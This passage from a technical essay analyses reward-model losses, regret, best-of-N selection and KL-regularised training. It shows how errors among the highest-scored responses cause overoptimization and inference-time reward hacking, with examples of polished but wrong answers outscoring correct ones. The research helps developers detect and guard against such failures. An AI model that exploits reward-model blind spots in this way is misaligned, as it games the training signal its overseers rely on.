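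Even here, cross-entropy and regret weight larger errors differently. In the earlier example, where 90% of annotators prefer A, a prediction of 0.6 is 1.6 times as bad as one of 0.99 under cross-entropy. The policy's regret is 0.311 for the 0.6 prediction and 0.071 for the 0.99 prediction, a ratio of 4.4.

The match disappears when β or the starting policy changes. At β = 5, a small score error does only 1.2 times as much harm on an evenly split pair as on a pair split 99 to 1, but cross-entropy still penalises it 25 times as much. If β = 1 and the starting policy produces a bad response 99 times as often as a good one, while 99% of annotators prefer the good one, the ideal policy produces the two equally often. An error in their score difference then does as much harm as it can on any pair, but cross-entropy gives it only 1/25 of the weight it would give the same error on an evenly split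 pair.

Multiplying each pair's cross-entropy by the right weight would remove both differences for small errors. Dividing the coefficients in the two sums gives the ideal pair weight:

w(y, y′) = π*(y) π*(y′) / (β · μ(y, y′) · η(1 − η)),

where η is the true preference probability. The weight is high for pairs that the ideal policy often produces, that the data rarely contain, and on which annotators nearly agree.

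Ordinary cross-entropy can still reach the ideal policy without these weights. Wu and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model by maximum likelihood and using its scores directly brings regret below any chosen level ε with a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε. Their proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that the data cover the starting policy's responses. The bound also contains a factor of exp(2/β), so the guarantee can require very many comparisons when the KL penalty is weak. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly notes that under a weak penalty, a small gap between two scores can move a large amount of probability, so an error that looks minor in reward learning can become serious in the policy.

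### Four responses

Suppose four responses A, B, C and D have true rewards 3, 2, 0 and −1. The starting policy produces each equally often, β = 1, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. The ideal policy produces A 69.6% of the time, B 25.6%, C 3.5% and D 1.3%.

One reward model swaps the scores of A and B and is otherwise correct. Another swaps only C and D. Both order five of the six pairs correctly, and both have an average cross-entropy of 0.43 over the six pairs, compared with 0.33 for the true rewards. But the first loses 0.440 of true reward, 20 times as much as the second, which loses 0.022.

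Swapping A and B makes the policy produce A 25.6% of the time and B 69.6%, which moves 44.0% of the probability from a response worth 3 to one worth 2. Swapping C and D moves 2.2% of the probability from a response worth 0 to one worth −1. Neither swap changes the KL penalty, so the regrets equal the losses in true reward, 0.44 and 0.022. The variance formula gives 0.38 and 0.023, which is close even though a swap is not a small error.

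A loss on score differences can separate these two models only if it weights the six pairs unequally. The true rewards are symmetric around 1, so for each mistake the first model makes, the second makes a matching one on a pair with the same true difference. With equal weights, the Brier score, exponential loss and any improper loss on score differences would therefore also tie.

| Pair | True difference | Annotators preferring the better response | Share of weight in regret | Share of weight in cross-entropy | Ideal pair weight (C and D = 1) |
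|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 73% | 79.6% | 32.4% | 403 |
| A and C | 3 | 95% | 10.8% | 7.5% | 238 |
| A and D | 4 | 98% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 224 |
| B and C | 2 | 88% | 4.0% | 17.3% | 38 |
| B and D | 3 | 95% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 32 |
| C and D | 1 | 73% | 0.2% | 32.4% | 1 |

Cross-entropy gives the pair A and B the same weight as the pair C and D because annotators are equally divided on both, while regret gives A and B about 400 times the weight of C and D. With the ideal pair weights, the first model's excess cross-entropy becomes 0.447 and the second's becomes 0.022, almost exactly their regrets.

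Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make a similar comparison with continuous rewards, reversing the order of either the best or the worst responses. They find that errors among the best responses do the most damage, and best-of-N is also sensitive to these errors.

However, the ideal pair weights can understate the harm of overrating a response that the ideal policy rarely produces. Suppose a reward model scores A, B and C correctly but gives D a score of 4 instead of −1. The ideal policy almost never produces D, so the variance formula predicts a regret of only 0.16. But the learned policy produces D 66% of the time, and the true regret is 2.23. Cross-entropy with the ideal weights would assign this error a loss of 0.74, a third of the true regret. An equally large error in the other direction, with D scored at −6, causes a regret of only 0.012.

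Bounds that hold for large errors therefore average the error over the learned policy. Hong and colleagues' proof shows that if no score is below the true reward, regret is at most the mean squared error under the learned policy divided by 2β. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a bound twice as large. For the overscored D, the tighter bound is 8.2, far above the true regret.

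### Choosing pairs with the policy

A developer cannot compute the ideal weights, because they depend on the true rewards. A developer who is still collecting labels can use the current policy in place of the ideal one, as *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) does. *PILAF* shows that when both responses in each pair come from the current policy, the gradient of cross-entropy does not point in the direction that most improves the true KL-regularised objective.

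Their theoretical scheme, T-PILAF, mixes two kinds of pair. Sometimes it draws both responses from the current policy π. At other times it draws one from a version of π tilted towards high scores, multiplying each probability by e^r, and one from a version tilted towards low scores, multiplying by e^(−r). After the scheme's weighting of prompts, a pair counts in proportion to π(y)π(y′)(1 + e^Δ) in one order and π(y)π(y′)(1 + e^(−Δ)) in the other. The average of the two is

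π(y) π(y′) / (2p(1 − p)).

This has the form of the ideal pair weight, with the current policy in place of the ideal one and p in place of η. The denominator cancels cross-entropy's down-weighting of nearly certain pairs. Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient then points in the same direction as that of the true objective, apart from a second-order error.

An experiment with PILAF, a simplified version of the method, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and used a strong reward model in place of annotators. In the variant of DPO that collects new pairs after each pass through the data, PILAF reduced the annotation and computation needed by more than 40%. The result supports taking the policy into account when choosing pairs, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the p(1 − p) correction.

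### Why labels do not give regret directly

A developer with a fixed data set might prefer to minimise regret directly, which numerical ratings would make possible in principle. The policy's value J(π_r) is linear in the true reward r*, so if each rating equals r* plus noise that averages to zero, the average rating of the policy's responses, minus the KL penalty, is an unbiased estimate of J(π_r). Some projects do collect ratings. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer, which Zhao and colleagues mention, annotators score responses on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness.

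If a pairwise label is coded as 1 when the annotator picks A and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability η that the annotator picks A. But regret depends on the reward difference, which is the log-odds log(η/(1 − η)), and the log-odds of an average probability generally differs from the average of the log-odds. For example, if annotators split evenly on one pair and 99 to 1 in favour of A on another, the average probability is 0.745, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.07, while the average reward difference is 2.30.

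No way of scoring single labels gives an unbiased estimate of the log-odds. If a label for A scores a and a label for B scores b, the expected score is ηa + (1 − η)b, which is linear in η, and the log-odds are not. With n labels for the same pair, the expected score is a polynomial in η of degree at most n. A polynomial stays finite as η approaches 1 and the log-odds do not, so no fixed number of labels gives an unbiased estimate for every η.

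A variable number of labels does. Ask annotators one after another until someone disagrees with the first. If k annotators picked A before one picked B, estimate the reward difference as

1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k,

and use the negative of this sum if the first k picked B. The expected value is exactly log(η/(1 − η)), because the sums in the expectation are the power series for −log(1 − η) and −log η. The method needs three labels on average for an even pair and about 100 for a pair split 99 to 1. A data set with one label per pair cannot supply them.

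### A loss that counts score errors equally

A proper loss does not have to estimate the reward difference from each label. It only has to reach its minimum, on average, at the true difference, and it can do so while penalising the same score error equally on every pair. Let Δ be the winner's score minus the loser's, and take the loss

exp(−Δ) − Δ.

To check that it is proper, fix the order of the pair, so that Δ = r(A) − r(B) and a label for B reverses the sign. The expected loss is

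η(e^(−Δ) − Δ) + (1 − η)(e^Δ + Δ),

and its slope with respect to Δ is

(1 + e^Δ) · (1 − η − η e^(−Δ)).

The first factor is always positive. The second is negative when e^Δ is below η/(1 − η) and positive when it is above. The only minimum is therefore at the true log-odds, and the loss is strictly proper with the logistic link of the Bradley-Terry model.

The second derivative of the expected loss is η e^(−Δ) + (1 − η) e^Δ. At the minimum, the first term equals 1 − η and the second equals η, so the curvature is 1 whatever the value of η. An error of δ in the score difference then has an excess loss of about

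½ δ².

The factor p(1 − p) no longer appears. In the threshold representation, the loss has weight 1/(c(1 − c))², the square of cross-entropy's weight. At a threshold of 0.99, the weight is about 10,200, compared with 101 for cross-entropy.

The loss still averages over whichever pairs the data contain. If a developer could draw both responses in each pair independently from the ideal policy, the excess loss from small errors would be 2β times the regret. In the four-response example, where all six pairs are equally common, the loss gives the two reward models the same score, as every such loss must.

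Qingyuan Zhao derived the same formula, up to a constant, in *Covariate Balancing Propensity Score by Tailored Loss Functions* (2016), for medical and social studies without random assignment. Researchers in such studies estimate each person's probability of receiving a treatment, then weight people by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they actually received. Zhao chose the scoring rule to suit the effect being estimated, and this rule suits the average effect over everyone. The same inverse weights appear in preference training, where a label to which the model gave probability p produces a slope of size 1/p.

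*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) derives the loss from methods for estimating the ratio between two probability distributions. It uses the loss in place of cross-entropy in DPO, where Δ is the score difference implied by the policy.

### The price of equal treatment

Inverse weighting gives surprising labels very large gradients. At Δ = −4, where the model gave the observed winner a probability of only 1.8%, the gradient with respect to Δ is about 56 in size, against 0.98 for cross-entropy. For a pair with equal scores, the sizes are 2 and 0.5. One surprising label at Δ = −4 therefore has as large a gradient as 28 labels on equal-score pairs under the new loss, but only about two under cross-entropy. If the model gave the winner a probability of 0.0001, the gradient under the new loss is 10,000 in size.

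Some of these surprising labels reflect real minority opinions. If 98.2% of annotators prefer A, each label for B needs about 55 times the influence of a label for A for the two groups to have equal total influence. But a mistaken click has the same effect as a real minority opinion, and when true disagreement is rare, most surprising labels may be mistakes. Mislabelled pairs can then dominate training, particularly when many pairs share the same parameters.

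Correct labels also become less useful. Suppose labels split evenly on half the pairs and 99 to 1 on the other half, and training estimates one parameter, such as a bonus for length, that affects every score difference equally. With n labels, the variance of the estimate is about 7.7/n under cross-entropy and 52.5/n under exp(−Δ) − Δ, so the second loss needs almost seven times as many labels for the same precision.

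The labels are part of the cause. A label on a pair split 99 to 1 gives little information about whether the true reward difference is 4 or 5, since annotators nearly always pick the same response in either case. Zhao, Ye and colleagues' bounds reflect this. When rewards range from 0 to B, the number of comparisons in their guarantee grows with e^B, whereas the number of numerical ratings grows with B². They attribute the exponential factor to the non-linear link between rewards and preferences. The loss exp(−Δ) − Δ requires equal accuracy on all pairs, including those whose labels are least informative about the reward difference.

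In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the loss neither clearly helped nor clearly failed. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and used GPT-4 to judge its responses. The model trained with the loss won 48.5% of comparisons with the data set's preferred responses and 71.5% with the starting model's responses, exactly the same as DPO with cross-entropy. Its responses were slightly more varied by entropy and slightly less varied by two other measures. DPO starts with every Δ at zero, so the largest gradients appear only once the policy has moved away from the starting model. Kim and colleagues also didn't train a separate reward model, so their experiment doesn't show whether the loss would give better scores for a later round of KL-regularised training.

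## Why errors among the highest-scored responses matter most

In the four-response example, regret gave the two best responses about 400 times the weight of the two worst. Best-of-N also depends mainly on the top of the ranking, and the number of samples N determines how strongly.

### Which responses best-of-N returns

Suppose we rank all the responses that the starting policy might give to a prompt by their learned score r. Let u be a response's position in this ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, so that a response at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of the others. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of the responses at position u. If the reward model orders responses correctly, Q rises all the way to u = 1.

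A sampled response is equally likely to land at any position. All N samples land below u with probability u^N, so the position of the highest-scored sample has density N u^(N−1). The expected true reward of best-of-N is therefore

J*(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, developed this way of analysing best-of-N, and Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, built a test of reward models on it. As N grows, the density piles up near u = 1:

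| N | Selections from the top 10% of scores | Selections from the top 1% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% |
| 256 | almost all | 92% |

Accuracy gives little weight to the highest-scored responses. If a developer draws test pairs at random from the starting policy, only 2% of the pairs include a response from the top 1%. A reward model that is wrong about that whole group can therefore lose at most two percentage points of accuracy, even though the group supplies almost half of the responses that best-of-64 returns.

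*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports an example in which a reward model scored a wrong answer above 99.8% of the responses in the experiment. The answer was long and laid out its reasoning in steps, but it ignored the required format. If the top 0.2% of scores for a prompt all belong to answers like this one, best-of-16 returns a wrong answer 3% of the time and best-of-1,000 does so 86% of the time.

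The formula for J*(N) contains the scores only through the positions u, which is why only their order matters under best-of-N.

### When more samples lower the true reward

One more sample changes the outcome only if it outscores the best of the first N. The chance that the earlier best lies below position u and the new sample lies above it is u^N(1 − u). Adding up the changes in Q that the new sample passes over gives

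J*(N+1) − J*(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

The factor u^N(1 − u) is never negative, so adding samples can lower the true reward only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scored responses are worse on average than lower-scored ones. The factor is largest at u = N/(N+1), so the effect of adding a 65th sample (N = 64) depends most on the ranking around the 98.5th percentile.

Gui and colleagues prove that J*(N) never has more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, J*(N) has at most one peak, and a developer can stop at the first N where another sample does not help. Khalaf and colleagues state a similar theorem for any bounded true reward, but the single peak depends on the shape of Q. For example, if responses are good between the 50th and 99th percentiles and above the 99.99th, and bad everywhere else, best-of-N returns a good response 49% of the time at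 N = 1, 92% at N = 5, 6% at N = 500 and almost 100% at N = 100,000. Averaging over easy and hard prompts can also produce a curve with several turning points.

Results at small N depend little on the far end of Q. If two reward models differ only in the top 0.1% of scores, their results differ by at most 1.6% of the range of true rewards under best-of-16, but can differ by 63% under best-of-1,000. A test with a fixed number of responses per prompt therefore cannot rule out a decline at larger N.

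### How the tails of the errors shape the outcome

Whether Q starts to fall depends on how the reward model's largest errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues first assume that each score r is a bounded true reward r* plus a random error that does not depend on r*. A very high score can then come from a good response or a large error. For a given score, if the response is one unit better, the error must be one unit smaller. The top scores are informative about quality only if the smaller error is much more likely than the larger one.

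A better response needs a smaller error to reach the same high score. With Gaussian errors, the advantage of needing a smaller error keeps growing as scores rise, so the highest scores come almost entirely from the best responses. Best-of-N keeps improving, although the gains become very slow. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, the advantage stays constant, so the true reward levels off between the average and the best. With heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls only as a power of their size, the advantage disappears, so an extreme score gives no information about quality and best-of-N returns to the average of a random response. If some smaller N did better than random, there is a best N beyond which more samples lower the true reward.

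The result changes if errors are larger for poor responses. Even with Gaussian errors, the highest scores then come from the responses with the widest error distributions, and best-of-N can do worse than choosing at random.

The table compares the four cases, assuming that half of all responses are good (true reward 1) and half are poor (true reward 0). For each score, it gives the share of responses with that score that are good. All errors have scale 1, except those of poor responses in the last column, which have scale 2.

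| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors (Student t, 3 degrees of freedom) | Gaussian errors, wider for poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% | 14% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% | under 0.1% |

For the same half-good, half-poor population, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5 for Student t errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails, so the decline starts at a smaller N when tails are heavier. Tripling the size of the errors barely changes the best N.

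A closer overall match between scores and true rewards delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. In simulations with heavy-tailed errors, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later loss by about 40%. In another simulation, where errors were largest for poor responses, best-of-N performance still declined after N = 32 even though the reward model ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

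Even rare heavy-tailed errors come to dominate the highest scores as N grows. If one response in a thousand receives such an error and the rest receive Gaussian ones, the most extreme scores still come mostly from the heavy-tailed errors. By the earlier bound, though, these rare errors do almost no harm at N = 16.

### Correct and incorrect answers as rivals

Answers to mathematics and programming problems are either right or wrong, so researchers can compare the scores of the two groups directly. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored incorrect one.

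If both groups have Gaussian scores, the highest of n scores is roughly the group's mean plus √(2 log n) times its standard deviation. The means matter most for small N and the standard deviations for large N. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the wider spread, best-of-N improves and then declines. The two maxima draw level at about

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

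where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, c marks correct answers and w marks wrong ones. With means one unit apart, n* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. A small change in spread can therefore decide whether a developer ever encounters the decline.

Going from one sample to two helps exactly when pairwise accuracy exceeds 50%, meaning that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. The limit as the number of samples grows depends instead on the tails of the score distributions.

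This account agrees with the one based on error tails. For right-or-wrong answers, the odds that a response with score s is correct are the overall odds multiplied by the ratio of the correct responses' score density at s to the incorrect responses' density there, so the two densities determine Q. If errors do not depend on correctness, both groups' scores have the same spread, and with Gaussian scores the odds of correctness keep rising with s. The last column of the table above shows the decline that occurs when the incorrect group has a wider spread. Yano and colleagues' version has the advantage that a researcher with labelled answers can measure both distributions without assuming that errors are independent of quality.

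Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers generally had higher mean scores, but incorrect answers often had larger variance, the pattern that makes best-of-N accuracy decline. They also tested a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two Gaussian distributions to the scores so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops once the number of samples passes the estimated n*. With the reward model that declined most often, the rule improved accuracy and used fewer samples on the problems where best-of-N declined. It did not improve accuracy where best-of-N kept improving, and it can stop too early if the higher-scoring group is the incorrect one.

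### The same weighting in KL-regularised training

Zhang and colleagues prove a matching result for KL-regularised training. Their theorem assumes that the true rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the reward model gives every response with true reward r* the score f(r*), and that these scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Under these assumptions, a response's score equals its position u, and Q(u) is the true reward f⁻¹(u) of the responses that the reward model placed there. KL-regularised training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β), up to a constant, so the policy's expected true reward is

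∫₀¹ Q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

This is also the policy's win rate against the starting policy. The KL divergence depends only on β, because every rearrangement has the same distribution of scores. Comparing reward models at the same β therefore compares them at the same distance from the starting policy.

Best-of-N and KL-regularised training average the same curve Q with different weights, but the weights are nearly the same when 1/β = N. At β = 1/64, the trained policy and best-of-64 both draw 47% of their responses from the top 1% of scores. Their KL divergences are 3.16 and 3.17, respectively.

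The exponential weight determines how much the loss from an error depends on its position in the ranking. Suppose a reward model reverses the order of the responses within a band containing a fraction c of all responses. The loss is e^((1−c)/β) times as large when the band is at the top of the ranking as when it is at the bottom. For c = 0.1, this factor is 2.5 at β = 1 and about 8,100 at β = 0.1. Under a strong KL penalty (large β), the factor is close to 1, so position hardly matters.

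The next table applies the theorem to reward models that reverse half of the ranking.

| β | Correct ranking | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

With the top half of the ranking reversed, true reward peaks near β = 0.2 and then falls back towards the starting policy's value of 0.5, a pattern called overoptimization. With the bottom half reversed, true reward keeps rising and soon matches the reward under the correct ranking.

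Zhang and colleagues' own curves have the same shape. They find that a reward model that ranks the best 10% of responses correctly gives a near-optimal win rate at moderate KL divergence, even if it misgrades all the others. Once it ranks the best 40% correctly, even the worst possible ordering of the rest barely lowers the win rate. They conclude that ranking the best responses accurately is enough to guide training.

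That conclusion relies on the rearrangement assumption. If the best 10% of responses already fill the top 10% of scores, no poor response can enter. Real reward models both misorder excellent responses and give very high scores to poor ones, and the second error does as much damage as the first. In the four-response example, overscoring the worst response did more damage than swapping the best two. The errors that matter are therefore those among the responses the model scores highest, and the model must score poor responses low enough to keep them out of that group. The even spread of scores also rules out the heavy tails that reduce best-of-N to average quality.

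Training algorithms also give top scores extra influence at each step. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on a reward model for programming agents, describes this effect for policy-gradient methods. These methods sample several attempts and raise or lower the probability of each according to its score. If a failed attempt has the highest score in the batch, it receives the largest weight in the update, so the policy becomes more likely to fail in the same way.

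### Rubrics that separate the best responses

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues scored responses with rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, checked the responses against them.

The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 two responses and asked it to revise the rubric to distinguish between them. To vary the quality of the responses, they took "good" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other versions used four rounds, either with great pairs or with responses drawn from 16 different models. For one medical prompt, two great responses tied at first because both gave the right diagnosis and called it an emergency. GPT-4.1 then added a criterion on urgent imaging, which separated them.

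The researchers then used each set of rubrics as the reward for training Qwen3-8B-Base. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. The researchers also measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong responses and pairs of weak ones. They counted ties as errors, so accuracy could fall below 50% even if the rubric didn't favor worse responses.

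| Rubric | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Win rate, general prompts | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 31.3% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 33.5% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 36.8% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 38.7% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
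| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 39.7% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The most informative comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, because only response quality differs. The great pair gave higher accuracy on strong responses and lower accuracy on weak ones, and the policy trained with it won more often in all three domains, as the theorem predicts.

The last two rows fit the pattern less well. Diverse pairs gave the best policies in every domain, but they were less accurate than four ordinary great pairs on strong responses and more accurate on weak ones. Something other than accuracy on strong responses must have contributed, perhaps the ability to recognise more kinds of failure.

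The researchers deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that disagreement between writer and judge could not affect the comparison. As a result, the win rates partly measure agreement with GPT-4.1. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria, offers a separate check. Scores on it rose from 0.291 with one good pair to 0.316 with one great pair and 0.351 with diverse pairs. In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on diverse pairs held their gains for much longer.

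Adding excellent responses to the training data did not help an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model in the same way. Training it on pairs from the starting policy led to a 26.8% win rate in the health domain, compared with 22.4% for pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged, so the researchers suspect that the reward model learned superficial features that appeal to the judge.

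### Selection rules that hedge

A developer who suspects errors among the highest-scored responses can also select less aggressively. Soft best-of-N draws one of the N samples at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the sample's score, instead of always returning the highest-scored one. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, after reversing the relation between score and true reward in the top 5% only. From around N = 50, soft best-of-N with the best β gave an expected true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. Finding the best β required true rewards for a sample of responses.

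*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that best-of-N can be suboptimal and proposes a more cautious rule, inference-time pessimism, which weights responses in proportion to their scores instead of exponentially. If one response scores 1 and another 0.5, soft best-of-N with β = 0.1 gives the first 148 times the weight of the second, while proportional weighting gives it twice the weight. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of responses that look unlike the training data.

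When the reward model is right, a cautious method can miss excellent responses, which may be rare. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, therefore move between exponential and proportional weights from prompt to prompt. Their rule becomes more cautious when many responses score close to the maximum. They call this a heavy tail, referring to the scores rather than the errors. In their tests with up to 1,024 samples, the rule reached higher true rewards than the cautious method and avoided the decline that best-of-N showed as samples increased. It needs no labels, but the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the top responses are good.

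### How often real reward models fail at the top

Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in PPE, a public collection of responses for evaluating reward models. PPE covers five tasks with checkable answers: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, broad academic questions, Python programming and following instructions. Each task has about 500 prompts, and each prompt has 32 responses drawn from four language models. Thirteen reward models scored the responses, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

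Their tail statistic is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scored responses minus the share among all 32, averaged over prompts. A negative value means that a response picked at random from the top four is less likely to be correct than one picked at random from all 32.

The statistic was negative in only six of the 65 combinations, all in Python programming. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. With four other reward models, the share was highest at N = 1, so any selection lowered it. One of these four has 340 billion parameters and lost 7.6 points by N = 32, so size alone did not prevent the decline. The highest-scored incorrect programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, and more of them ran without syntax errors and included documentation.

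The same reward model could succeed or fail depending on which language model wrote the program. For Eurus-RM-7B, the tail statistic was +0.13 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.13 on those by Claude 3 Haiku. A developer who changes the policy therefore needs to repeat the test.

Gui and colleagues tested whether the statistic could help choose N. They computed it on half of the prompts, capped N wherever the statistic was negative, and measured the benefit on the other half. Across the six failing combinations, the cap raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points compared with best-of-32. Soft best-of-N, tuned on the same labelled half, gained the same amount.

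Ordinary accuracy identified the harmful cases about as well as the tail statistic did. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a measure ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. It was 0.983 for the tail statistic and 0.972 for accuracy, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. The spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, scored 0.355, which is worse than chance.

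The result was close because the six failing reward models were poor across the whole ranking, not just at the top. Their accuracies on programming ranged from 39% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. A measure of the whole ranking was therefore enough to find them.

The audit could not have found a defect confined to the top 1%, because a pool of 32 responses usually contains none from that group. In another experiment, four reward models scored 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 school-level ones. None showed a statistically clear decline up to N = 256 when they saw the question and answer in the usual format. One did decline on the competition problems when the researchers removed the question and presented the answer as if it were the user's message. The correct share peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 points at N = 256. But accuracy had also dropped, from 74% to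 58%, so again the whole ranking had deteriorated. Replacing the question with a placeholder in the usual format caused no clear decline, which suggests that the unusual format was at least partly responsible.

The claim that only the tail matters is therefore true in the limit, as N grows without bound or β approaches zero. For the reward models and sample sizes in these tests, errors at the top mostly accompanied errors elsewhere, so accuracy was a good warning sign. Simulations show that a reward model can be accurate overall and still make errors at the top, but the audit found no real reward model that did. Weighting errors by their harm also has mixed results in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some wrong rankings are harmless or even helpful to policy-gradient training. Versions of accuracy that account for this usually predicted the trained model's performance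 better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes only weakly.

These results support giving the top of the ranking more weight in a loss, particularly for large N or small β, but not discarding the pairs lower down. A reward model needs those comparisons to learn which responses should not score highly.

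## Weighted scoring rules for tails, and whether they carry over to preferences

Weather forecasters and financial risk managers also care most about a small part of what they predict, such as storms and market crashes, and they have proper scoring rules that emphasise these extreme outcomes. The formulas do not apply directly to preference labels, but the principle behind them shows which ways of emphasising excellent responses are safe.

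### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that emphasising extreme events by scoring forecasts only when one occurred rewards exaggeration. In its simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, the unconditional forecaster knows only the overall distribution of outcomes, and the extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their average log scores, where lower is better. The last column uses a proper score for extremes, explained below.

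| Forecaster | All outcomes | Only the largest 5% of outcomes | Proper score for the largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1, partly because the noise happened to be high. The perfect forecaster could not foresee the noise and predicted about 0.7 on average, 1.4 too low. The extremist predicted about 3.2, only 1.1 too high. Scoring only the largest outcomes also leaves out the extremist's many false alarms on ordinary days.

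When the weight on a score depends on the outcome, the true distribution may no longer be the best forecast, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose outcomes have true density g(y), and an evaluator multiplies a strictly proper score by a weight w(y). Apart from a constant factor, the expected score is the same as if outcomes came from a density proportional to w(y)g(y). The best forecast is therefore that reweighted density, not g. If the weight is 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for all others, the best strategy is always to predict an extreme.

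The distortion also appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues scored four models of US inflation only on the quarters when inflation was high. All four seemed to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter. Under a proper weighted score, none of them did better a year ahead.

Selecting cases by the forecast does not cause this problem. An evaluator can check how often storms followed forecasts of a 90% chance, because the forecaster already had the information that determines which cases qualify.

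### Proper scores for extreme outcomes

One repair starts from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and let 1{y ≤ z} equal 1 if the actual outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

For each z, the integrand is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question: will the outcome be at most z? The threshold-weighted version gives some questions more weight:

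twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

An evaluator can emphasise wind speeds above 12 metres per second by setting w(z) to 1 above 12 and to 0 below. The rule still scores every forecast, and on calm days it penalises a high predicted chance of strong wind. The score is proper because each Brier score is proper and the evaluator fixes the weights before seeing the outcome. The weights w(z) apply to outcome values, whereas ω(c) applies to probabilities.

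The censored likelihood score adapts the log score instead. If f is the forecast density and w lies between 0 and 1,

CSL(f, y) = −w(y) log f(y) − (1 − w(y)) log(1 − ∫ w(z) f(z) dz).

With a weight of 1 above a threshold t and 0 below, an outcome y above t receives the ordinary log score, −log f(y). The score treats all outcomes below t as a single event and gives each of them −log F(t), where F(t) is the forecast probability of that event. This is the proper score in the last column of the table, and it ranks the extremist last.

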